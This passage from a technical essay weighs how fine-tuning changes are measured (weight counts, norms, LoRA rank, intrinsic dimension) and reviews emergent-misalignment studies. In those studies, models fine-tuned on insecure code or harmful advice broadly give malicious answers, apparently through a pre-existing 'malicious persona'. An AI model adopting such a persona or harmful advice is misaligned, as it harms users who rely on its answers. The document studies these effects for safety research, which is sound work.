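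### A huge change that does nothing

Norms avoid part of the rounding problem, since a tiny shift adds a tiny amount to a norm and a full 1 to a count. They have a problem of their own, which shows up even in a very simple network layer:

y = W₂ f(W₁ x).

Each row of W₁ feeds one hidden unit, f acts on every unit separately, and each column of W₂ carries one unit's result onwards. Now put the hidden units in a different order. If P is the matrix that does the reordering, the new weights are PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ, and the layer computes

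W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x).

Reordering the hidden units in a feed-forward layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output the same for every input, apart from rounding. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and 16,384 hidden units, swapping two units changes up to 16,384 stored numbers, and shuffling all of them changes up to 134 million.

The L2 norm does no better here than counting changed weights. If the weights average zero and different units' weights are unrelated, a full shuffle moves the matrices by about √2 times their L2 norm. Setting every weight to zero moves them by exactly their L2 norm, so by this measure the shuffle, which changes no behaviour, is about 40% larger than erasing the layer.

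A defender of weight norms can fairly answer that fine-tuning doesn't shuffle hidden units. In principle, one could also try every possible order of the units and use the smallest distance. That would deal with this example, but other transformations have the same effect, including the rotations Zhu and colleagues used, which blend weights together. It would always be uncertain whether the remaining distance had anything to do with behaviour.

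### A tiny change that ruins a model

At the other extreme, removing certain individual weights, called "super weights", makes a model's predictions much worse. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set to zero the super weights that Mengxia Yu and colleagues had located in five models. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B's accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

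OLMo-7B still got 60.5% of the same questions right, down from 73.3%. Picking the most likely of four given answers is much easier than writing text, so a multiple-choice exam can miss most of the damage. This is a reason for caution about premise 3 of the argument for separability, the claim that competence survived the intervention.

Watching for changes to large weights isn't enough either. Subramanian and colleagues also set the largest weights in five other models to zero, with no measurable effect. Zeroing a single weight of size v is a change of exactly v in the L1, L2 and spectral norms, so none of these norms can distinguish a deletion that breaks the model from a harmless one of the same size.

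Two of their training experiments were equally small by the number of weights that training could change, but they had opposite effects on accuracy. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy fell sharply, to 26%. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer, leaving the super weights alone, accuracy rose slightly, to 64%.

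### Most of a fine-tuning difference is dispensable

In 2023 Le Yu and colleagues introduced DARE (drop and rescale) in *Language Models are Super Mario*. DARE takes the difference between a fine-tuned model and its starting model, sets a random share p of its entries to zero, and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, it keeps one entry in ten and multiplies it by ten. Each entry keeps its original value on average, and because a unit adds up thousands of inputs, the random errors largely cancel. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the difference, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on what the model had learned from SFT.

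At p = 0.9, the number of changed weights falls by 90%. The L1 norm stays about the same, since a tenth as many entries are each ten times as large, and the L2 norm grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The model behaves much as before, even though the size of the change falls, stays the same or grows depending on the measure. The operation also weakens the contrast between dense SFT and sparse reinforcement learning, because it can often make the SFT change sparse after training.

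Newer experiments leave out part of the change during training instead. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then started again and trained only those. In the DPO experiment, the second model scored slightly higher on average than the first, 41.9 against 40.3. They also report that the two models' weights were identical to within 0.0001. That tolerance is loose for their learning rate of 0.0000005, because a weight moving by one learning rate per step would need 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. The test scores are better evidence that the model could perform as well without the movement that rounding had hidden.

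Even the largest changes can be replaceable. Subramanian and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on for OLMo-1B, found the 1,000 positions where it changed the weights most, and trained again with those positions frozen. Accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% for ordinary LoRA. So one can't find the essential part of a fine-tune by listing the weights that moved furthest. The 1,000 positions may still have mattered the first time, because the rest of the add-on could learn to compensate when they were frozen.

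The result of training can depend on which weights are trained, and a count of weights doesn't capture this. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train different selections of a model's weights. Training about 70% of the weights, mainly small ones and ones outside the matrices' dominant patterns, gave nearly the same result as training all of them. Training only the half most involved in those patterns gave the worst result of the selections they tried.

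### Comparing changes of preference with changes of skill

The count of changed weights depends heavily on the number format, the tolerance and whether an add-on has been merged into the weights. The norms of the change work better for ordinary fine-tunes, but reordering the hidden units can make them large without changing what the model computes. Both measures can be used to compare training runs with hand edits, but not to compare prompts, because changing a prompt changes no weights.

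No experiment here directly tests whether changes to a model's aims are smaller than changes to its competence, but Mukherjee and colleagues' models allow a rough comparison. Some were trained on people's preferences between answers, which are closer to aims than mathematics is, although people also prefer answers that are correct and clearly written. At the tolerance of 0.00001, preference training changed between 4% and 23% of the weights in their main set of models, while training on mathematics and reasoning changed between 14% and 32%.

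At the strictest tolerance, the share of weights that changed ranges from 12% to 50% for the preference-trained models and from 25% to 48% for the mathematics models. The preference figures are somewhat lower, but the gap isn't robust, since the ranges overlap and the models also differ in size, starting point and length of training. There are no comparable figures for the norms of changes to aims and skills, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that the norms correlate only weakly with forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. A low count or a small norm therefore doesn't show that an intervention left a model's competence unchanged.

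## The rank of the change

Adding 1 to a single weight of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is a rank-1 change, and so is adding 1/4,096 to every weight. Randomly adding or subtracting 1/4,096 at each weight almost certainly gives a change of rank 4,096, the highest possible for this matrix, even though its spectral norm is by far the smallest of the three. Rank is the number of independent directions in the change. It depends on how the altered entries relate to each other, so you can't work it out from the number of changed weights or from a norm.

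### How LoRA limits rank

A weight matrix W turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into an output Wx. LoRA freezes W, trains two thin matrices called A and B, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA.

For rank r, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. Most software also multiplies BA by a scaling factor. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the common choice α/r, where α is a constant the developer sets.

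At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. The add-on then works in three steps:

1. It takes the inner product of a and x, a single number that measures how well the input matches a.
2. It multiplies the column b by that number and by the scaling factor.
3. It adds the result to Wx.

A rank-1 add-on can only push the output forwards or backwards along b, whatever the input. A rank-32 add-on has 32 pairs of vectors, each with its own pattern to match and direction to push in, and the layer adds up the pushes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the add-on does nothing at first.

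The formula also explains why merging a rank-1 add-on generally alters all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, even though the add-on has only 8,192 trained numbers. Apart from the scaling factor, the amount added to the entry in row i and column j is bᵢ × aⱼ, which is zero only if bᵢ or aⱼ is zero. Conversely, adding 0.001 to each of the 4,096 diagonal weights alters only 0.02% of the entries, but the change has full rank.

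Rank does not measure the strength of a change. Doubling b doubles the size of the change but leaves its rank at 1. Setting a single super weight to zero is also a rank-1 change.

Exact rank is also hard to measure. When you merge a rank-1 update into bfloat16 weights, rounding changes the entries in unrelated ways, so the stored difference almost certainly has full rank. To recover the original rank of 1, you have to choose a threshold and ignore directions in which the change is weaker than that.

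Rank also describes the change to one matrix at a time, so a "rank 1" change to a model can involve one matrix or many. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used a single rank-1 adapter in one of its experiments. Putting a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 3 million trained parameters in total, by Thinking Machines' count.

### Emergent misalignment and how researchers score it

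Much of the evidence on how the rank of a change relates to a model's behavior comes from research on emergent misalignment. For the insecure-code experiment, Betley and colleagues used 6,000 training examples and a control set of coding requests paired with safe code.

They then asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, many times each. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

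*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the resulting rate of alarming answers is about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. So a typical affected model still behaves normally most of the time.

Any fine-tune changes a model somewhat, so the choice of control matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tunes eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, it also trains a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. Differences between the two models are therefore probably caused by the answers, although with one seed per model some may be due to chance.

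The misbehaviour is broad but uneven. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers in one subject (medicine, finance or sports) and one kind of task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment carried over more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. This counts slightly against the idea that fine-tuning installed one harmful aim, since an aim should show up across tasks. But the tasks themselves may partly explain the difference, because a summary leaves less room for harmful advice than an open question does, and prompts that left more room produced more misaligned answers.

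### Lower rank, broader misbehaviour

Drake and Eberstadt kept the insecure-code data fixed and varied the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using either LoRA at rank 32 or full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight. They ran each method with four random seeds and asked the resulting models the same eight questions.

The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 1.8% and less than 0.1%. LoRA on insecure code produced 3.3 percentage points more misalignment than LoRA on secure code, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 6.3. For full fine-tuning, the 95% interval for the same difference included zero. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data didn't make misalignment appear under full fine-tuning either.

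They then trained LoRA add-ons at four ranks:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

A model fine-tuned on code often answers ordinary questions with code, which would lower the overall rate even if its conduct had not improved, so the table also has a prose-only column. The decline appears in both columns.

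Of the four changes, the one with the lowest rank had the broadest effect on conduct and did the most damage to coherence, with about one answer in five failing the coherence test. This is a problem for premise 3 of the argument for separability, that competence survived. But coherence doesn't simply improve with capacity. In one full fine-tuning run, only 59% of answers were coherent, and many of that model's answers were code.

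The comparison across ranks is less reliable than the comparison with full fine-tuning, because it uses only one run per rank. The rank-32 run gave 5.1%, while the average over four seeds was 3.4%, so results clearly vary between runs. With 800 answers per rank, the gap between 10.4% and 1.3% is too large to be sampling noise, but something else may have varied along with rank.

Part of the decline could come from stronger training at higher ranks, because Drake and Eberstadt used a variant of LoRA whose scaling factor is α/√r instead of α/r. According to Thinking Machines' analysis, each of the r pairs contributes the same expected amount to the first training update. If α was the same at every rank, the √r variant would make that update eight times as large at rank 64 as at rank 1. Drake and Eberstadt give α = 64 for their other LoRA runs but no value for the ladder.

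### A ready-made persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the result to a persona that the model had before fine-tuning. Insecure code is something a malicious character in a pre-trained model's repertoire might write. Because a low-rank update can change the model in only a few directions, strengthening this persona is an easy way to make insecure code more probable, and the model then also answers unrelated questions as that persona. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it doesn't need the persona.

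To look for the persona, they subtracted the model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. They then measured the cosine between the resulting direction and the overall shift in activations that each fine-tune caused. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

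The positive values fit the account, although even at rank 1 most of the shift lay in other directions. The negative value supports it less than it seems to, because full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the instruction-tuned model away from the persona, by about the same amount on average over four seeds. Full fine-tuning on this kind of data seems to cause the reversal whether or not the code is secure.

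If the shortcut idea is right, pushing the starting model towards the persona should also make insecure code easier to predict. It did, with a loss slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so much of the benefit was not specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the slope for insecure code was only −0.004, which fits the claim that the model no longer needed the persona.

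The better evidence comes from experiments that interfered with training. When the persona direction was blocked during LoRA training, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was blocked. In another experiment, presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for reduced misalignment from 4.75% to zero. Both experiments used one seed per condition. The second used rank 32 both with and without the new framing, so rank alone can't determine how far misbehaviour spreads.

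Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the size of the update explains why full fine-tuning didn't spread misalignment. They penalised the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones, and the misalignment rate stayed at about 1% or below at every strength of penalty. They conclude that the structure of the update matters rather than its norm. This is a weak test because the model wrote no insecure code at the two strongest settings, so there was hardly any bad behaviour to spread.

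If the persona account is right, premise 4 of the argument for separability conflates how much a fine-tune can add to a model with how much of the existing model it can use. A low rank limits only what the fine-tune can add, and a tight limit there may even lead it to use more of what the model already has. The persona also came from pre-training, so the fact that a low-rank change can bring it out is no evidence that a change of similarly low rank could install an aim the model had never learned to imitate.

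### Data and models that break the pattern

Rank has had a clear effect in only one model, with one dataset. When Drake and Eberstadt tested the same series of ranks on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at about 2% or below at every rank. Gemma-2-27B, from another model family, learned to write about twice as much insecure code as its control but showed only borderline broad misalignment, at 1.7% against 0.5%. Researchers at OpenAI produced broad misalignment by fully fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, a method that did not produce it in Qwen2.5-32B.

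Full fine-tuning on overtly harmful data also caused misalignment that spread beyond the training topic. After training on bad medical advice, about 22% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 24%. The rate was 13.9% after training on risky financial advice and 6.4% after reckless advice on extreme sports. The sports advice was independently rated the most explicitly harmful of the three, so explicitness doesn't explain this order.

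Drake and Eberstadt suggest that whether training leads to the malicious persona depends on how close the training task is to it. Bad medical advice is close, so any training method leads to the persona. Insecure code is far away and leads to it only when a low rank favors that shortcut. They suppose that insecure code may be closer to the persona in GPT-4o.

This is hard to test, because their direct measure of distance barely separates medicine from code. They instead use the slope of the loss along the persona direction, and its size ranks the four datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates. But they measured the slope in the models after full fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet predict what a dataset will do to a fresh model.

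*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect of rank. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at three ranks, on data that included insecure code and bad medical advice. The pooled misalignment rate was 7% at rank 4, 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning on two other sets of harmful advice gave rates between 17% and 37%. The rank comparison used a single seed per condition, as Drake and Eberstadt's ladder did.

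Rank may mainly affect how well the model learns its training data, which would reconcile the results. A model that better learns to give harmful advice will give more of it, while one that better learns to write insecure code can end up confining the flaw to code. Nghiem and colleagues also put their add-ons on only two of the attention matrices in each layer, so the rank-4 models may not have had the capacity to learn much. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has tested different ranks on each type of data while keeping the model, the scaling and the placement of the add-ons fixed.

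A low-rank change can still reduce a model's competence. In their results, Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, fell by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 at all three ranks. Llama's and Qwen's scores changed by 0.03 or less.

### Rank 1 and rank 32 under repeated retraining

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the cycle starting with safe advice. One version used a single rank-1 adapter with α = 256, and the other used rank-32 adapters throughout the model with α = 64. Both versions became broadly misaligned.

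This confirms that one direction in one matrix can be enough. The two versions also differed in placement, learning rate and scaling, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rank. With the usual α/r scaling, the rank-1 product is multiplied by 256 and the rank-32 product by 2.

Rao and colleagues' first realignment result largely reflected answer length, so it does not show that a model's aims are easy to change. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the rank-1 model then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again.

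Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce the finding in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the rank-1 adapter's direction turns abruptly when misalignment appears. They saw one such turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and later phases showed many turns whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned. They argue that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work implied, not that it doesn't exist.

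The fine-tuned models showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They gave harmful answers to innocent questions but did not become much more willing to help with harmful requests. This bears on what changed in the model, because a general aim of causing harm would presumably have affected both behaviors.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

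Older papers treat LoRA as gentler than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports that, in tests on code and mathematics, LoRA at low ranks gained less skill in the new area than full fine-tuning but kept more of the old abilities.

Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) compared the weights produced by LoRA and full fine-tuning. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, which can be sorted from strongest to weakest. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, LoRA added strong pieces that the pre-trained matrix lacked, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning kept the matrix's main pieces much closer to the originals.

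LoRA's better results on forgetting and worse results on insecure code come from different models and different data, though together they resemble what separability predicts, which is a change in conduct without a loss of competence. In the models where misconduct spread most under LoRA, coherence was also lower.

Thinking Machines found a much smaller gap in learning between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate for each. On small and medium datasets, LoRA of sufficient rank learned as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank add-ons kept pace at first, then fell behind after a number of steps that grew with the rank, as if they had run out of capacity. So the rank a fine-tune needs seems to depend on how much there is to learn from the data.

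The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so it is easy to compare the two unfairly. Drake and Eberstadt used 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, but their scaling factor for LoRA at rank 32 was 64/√32, or about 11, compared with 1 for Thinking Machines. The larger factor roughly makes up for LoRA's low learning rate, so the learning rates probably don't explain the main contrast between the methods.

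A fine-tune can also have a far higher rank than the behaviour requires. Drake and Eberstadt took the weight changes from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and kept only the strongest R directions in each matrix. Misalignment returned gradually as they raised R, so this change was spread over many directions. Yet a rank-1 adapter trained on harmful financial advice produced the same sort of misbehaviour in a smaller Qwen2.5 model. High rank in a fine-tuned model may therefore reflect the training method more than the difficulty of the change. The lowest rank that can produce the behaviour is more informative, but finding it takes a separate training run for each rank tested.

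On that stricter version of the measure, rank 1 is also enough for some gains in skill. Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, with correct answers as the reward, and rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. They had expected this because about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt, provide 320,000 bits of information, and the rank-1 add-ons had about 3 million trained numbers in which to store them. Such training may only bring out mathematics the model had already learned in pre-training, but the same may be true of the malicious persona. Rank 1 is enough to make one model better at mathematics and to make another give harmful advice, so a low rank can't show that a fine-tune changed a model's aims without changing its competence.

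## Intrinsic dimension and the number of trained parameters

Adding a rank-1 add-on to every weight matrix in a model still means training millions of numbers. Researchers can train far fewer if they decide in advance how each number will change the weights, because one number can then shift billions of weights together. Intrinsic dimension measures how few such numbers a task needs.

### Training inside a random slice

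Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, explain intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. In a list of 1,000 numbers, the first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Because there are only ten requirements, you can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions that remain, 1,000 − 990 = 10.

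Nobody can count a neural network's requirements like this, so Li and colleagues estimate the figure by training. If θ₀ is the list of D starting weights, they write the trained weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where z is a list of d numbers and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only z, which starts at zero, and leaves θ₀ and P alone. Each number in z therefore pushes the whole network along one random direction. They repeat the training with larger and larger d. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the score that ordinary training achieves.

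Geometry explains why a random slice can contain a solution. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly hit an infinite flat sheet and miss a thin wire, but a random plane will hit the wire if the wire is infinitely long. In general, a random d-dimensional slice almost certainly meets a flat s-dimensional set of solutions if d + s is at least D. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability 1.

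Under this definition, Araya and colleagues prove, reordering the coordinates leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged. Shuffling hidden units only reorders the coordinates, so it doesn't affect this measure, though it makes weight norms unreliable. But the definition is too strict to use directly. A random plane can miss any set that doesn't extend to infinity, so every bounded set of solutions gets the maximum value D, whether it contains one solution or a great many. Accepting 90% of the full score helps because it enlarges the set of solutions, which makes a random plane more likely to hit it.

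Li and colleagues found that a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 trained numbers to learn to read handwritten digits. Across 20 such networks, this figure varied by a factor of only 1.33, although the largest network had 24 times as many weights as the smallest. Balancing a pole in a simulator took four numbers, and playing the video game Pong took about 6,000. Giving the digits random labels raised the figure for one large network from 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 trained numbers for each of the 50,000 labels it had to memorise. The measure therefore reflects a real property of the task, because a task with a pattern needs far fewer numbers than a task of the same size without one.

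The number of trained parameters has little to do with how many weights change. If no entry of P is zero, training 750 numbers generally changes all 199,210 weights.

### Why the result is an upper bound

If training succeeds with 750 numbers, 750 are enough. But if it fails with 700, a solution may still exist that the training algorithm didn't find.

The result also depends on P. Redrawing the random directions made little difference in Li and colleagues' digit experiments, but *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) cut the number of directions needed by roughly a factor of ten by taking them from the path that a network follows in ordinary training.

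A count of trained numbers is informative only if whoever chose the directions did not already know the fine-tuned weights. As an extreme case, suppose you have already fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, from weights θ₀ to weights θ¹. If P is the single column θ¹ − θ₀, setting z to 1 reproduces the whole fine-tune with one trained number, whatever the fine-tune did.

The threshold matters too. Li and colleagues first tried to match the full score, but the number this took varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of weights, so they settled on 90%. That is 90% of the full score, which can be much less than 90% of what training adds. If full training reaches 85% on a yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5%. Always giving the commoner answer scores at least 50%, so reaching the threshold takes at most about three-quarters of the improvement over that. A stricter measure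 is the share of the gap recovered,

(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀),

where s₀ is the starting model's score, s₁ is the score after full fine-tuning and s is the score after training only a few numbers.

### Pre-training lowers the number

Li and colleagues mostly started from random weights, whereas Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) started from pre-trained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. One of their tasks was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, using MRPC, a dataset with about 3,700 training examples. With 207 trained parameters, RoBERTa-Large, which has a few hundred million weights, reached 90% of the score it gets when all its weights are trained.

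That version of the method used some of the numbers to set a separate scale for each layer. Without these scales, the method needed 322 numbers, another example of the projection affecting the count. Aghajanyan and colleagues also had to use a special kind of projection, because an ordinary random matrix for 1,000 trained numbers would have taken 1.42 terabytes of memory. They expect the true figure to be much lower than 207.

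The starting model made a larger difference. On the same task, BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 numbers, and RoBERTa-Base needed 896. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured it every 10,000 steps on six tasks. The model needed fewer and fewer numbers as pre-training went on, although pre-training did not include those tasks. Tasks that are hard for such models needed more numbers throughout.

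Across a range of published models, larger ones tended to need fewer trained parameters. This is only a correlation, since the models also differed in their pre-training, and a controlled comparison would have cost too much. In Li and colleagues' digit networks, by contrast, size hardly mattered. Having more weights doesn't by itself reduce the number of parameters that must be trained, so the larger language models probably needed fewer because of what they learned in pre-training.

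These results are from 2020 and come from sentence classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Newer work finds a similar dependence on the starting model. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a very small fine-tune brought out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on the same maths problems with the reasoning written out in different styles, and found that the intrinsic dimension also varied with the style.

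*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., NeurIPS 2025) measures how much of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one can be recovered by training a small number of parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered half of the gap in the best case and less on some tasks. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Across different tasks, model families and model sizes, a logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered. Such a curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The paper presents these parameter counts as upper bounds.

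The paper interprets such small numbers as a sign of elicitation, meaning that fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has. Teaching means giving the model an ability it lacks. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two can look identical before fine-tuning, because a model may fail a test equally badly whether the ability is hidden or missing. *Bits That Count* reports that reaching comparable performance takes orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching. If so, a very low count is evidence about what the starting model already contained.

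### How TinyLoRA trains 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the count lower still with a method they call TinyLoRA. For a weight matrix W, it goes as follows:

1. Split W into rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and keep the two strongest.
2. Add to W a new mixture of these two pieces. A 2-by-2 matrix R controls how much each input direction feeds each output direction.
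3. Write R as v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ, where the P's are fixed random 2-by-2 matrices, and train only the v's.
4. Use the same v's for many weight matrices.

The whole update is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where V holds the two input directions, Σ the two strengths and U the two output directions.

*How Low Can You Go* (2026), which reruns TinyLoRA at sizes from one trained parameter upwards, counts 196 weight matrices to adapt in Qwen2.5-7B. Training one number per matrix would give 196 parameters, and sharing one number across all the matrices would give 1. The figure of 13 is consistent with sharing one number within each group of up to 16 matrices, since 196/16 is 12.25, which rounds up to 13.

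A TinyLoRA change can be larger than a rank-1 LoRA change when measured by rank, but far smaller when measured by the number of trained parameters. On the same model, a rank-1 LoRA has about 2.5 million trained numbers. TinyLoRA with 13 trained numbers, fewer by a factor of nearly 200,000, can change each matrix by up to rank 2. Before rounding, both methods change nearly every weight in the adapted matrices.

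The 13 numbers aren't directly comparable with Aghajanyan and colleagues' 207 either. The directions in U and V come from the strongest patterns in the model's own weights, so they depend partly on pre-training. Even with a fixed count of trained numbers, their arrangement matters. In tests on 3-billion-parameter models, Morris and colleagues generally got better results when they trained more numbers per matrix and shared them less. Keeping more than two pieces of each matrix worsened performance, perhaps because the few trained numbers then had to control more fixed directions at once.

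### What was the score before training?

In their main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They report a starting score of 76%, which rose to 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, which they attribute to example answers being a noisier signal than rewards.

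The SFT result also shows that a failed run is weak evidence that too few parameters were trained. Someone who had tried only SFT would have concluded that 13 parameters were far too few to reach 91%.

However, a table in the same paper gives the untrained 7-billion-parameter model 88.2% on GSM8K. The 76.0% in that table is for the 3-billion-parameter model. From 88.2%, the rise to 91% is about 3 points instead of 15. Kaitchup's newsletter post *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??* describes the result as a rise from around 88% to around 91% and calls the experiments interesting but incomplete.

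The 7-billion-parameter model may have scored about 76% in one test set-up and 88.2% in another, since the table takes its untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from another team, Zeng and colleagues. The 76% could instead be the smaller model's score, reported by mistake. But Morris and colleagues report that training a single parameter with reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score by 4 points, which from 76% would be about 80%. It would be strange for a model that started at 88% to end up at 80% after being rewarded for correct answers.

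That explanation would make the 15-point gain a valid measurement but a less impressive one. If a different prompt or method of extracting the final answer adds 12 points, much of the gain could come from the model learning to answer in the form the test expects. Donoway and colleagues treat learning a format as distinct from acquiring a capability. Testing the untrained model in exactly the same set-up as the trained ones and reading its wrong answers would show whether much of the gain came from learning the format.

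The same table covers a separate experiment, in which Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on GSM8K and five harder sets. The last column is the share of the gap recovered, calculated from the averages:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | Average of six tests | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 49 | 91.5% | 49.6% | 62% |
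| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% | 87% |
| 392 | 92.2% | 54.4% | 95% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% | 100% |

GSM8K is a poor test for this purpose because the model already scores above 82.5%, which is 90% of the fully fine-tuned score, before fine-tuning. By Li and colleagues' rule, the task's intrinsic dimension is therefore zero. The harder tests leave more room for improvement. On MATH 500, for example, training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%.

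The rise of nearly 10 points in the average between 0 and 13 trained parameters is still uncertain, because it compares scores from two different teams. The comparison between 13 and 100,352 parameters is more reliable, since Morris and colleagues produced both scores. Training more than 7,000 times as many parameters added 4.5 points. So training a few hundred parameters produces nearly all of the effect that the maths training has on this model.

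### Had Qwen seen the problems before?

Morris and colleagues themselves note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training (Wu and colleagues, 2025). If so, the 13 numbers might be helping the model to recall solutions more than to reason.

Llama models also improved, but Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many trained numbers to reach the same score. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved, though it reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500. With 100, a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 60% and a Qwen model of the same size scored 74%. Contamination could explain this difference, but so could architecture or the rest of the pre-training data. Llama's improvement suggests that prior exposure doesn't fully explain the gains, unless Llama had seen similar problems too.

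Morris and colleagues theorize that the knowledge is already in the model and only the style has to change. Learning to write longer answers may be enough, since writing out more steps is known to help with maths. In their runs, models with more trained parameters tended to write longer responses. The researchers also say that their findings may not carry over from maths to other fields such as science or creative writing.

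### Comparing changes of skill with changes of aim

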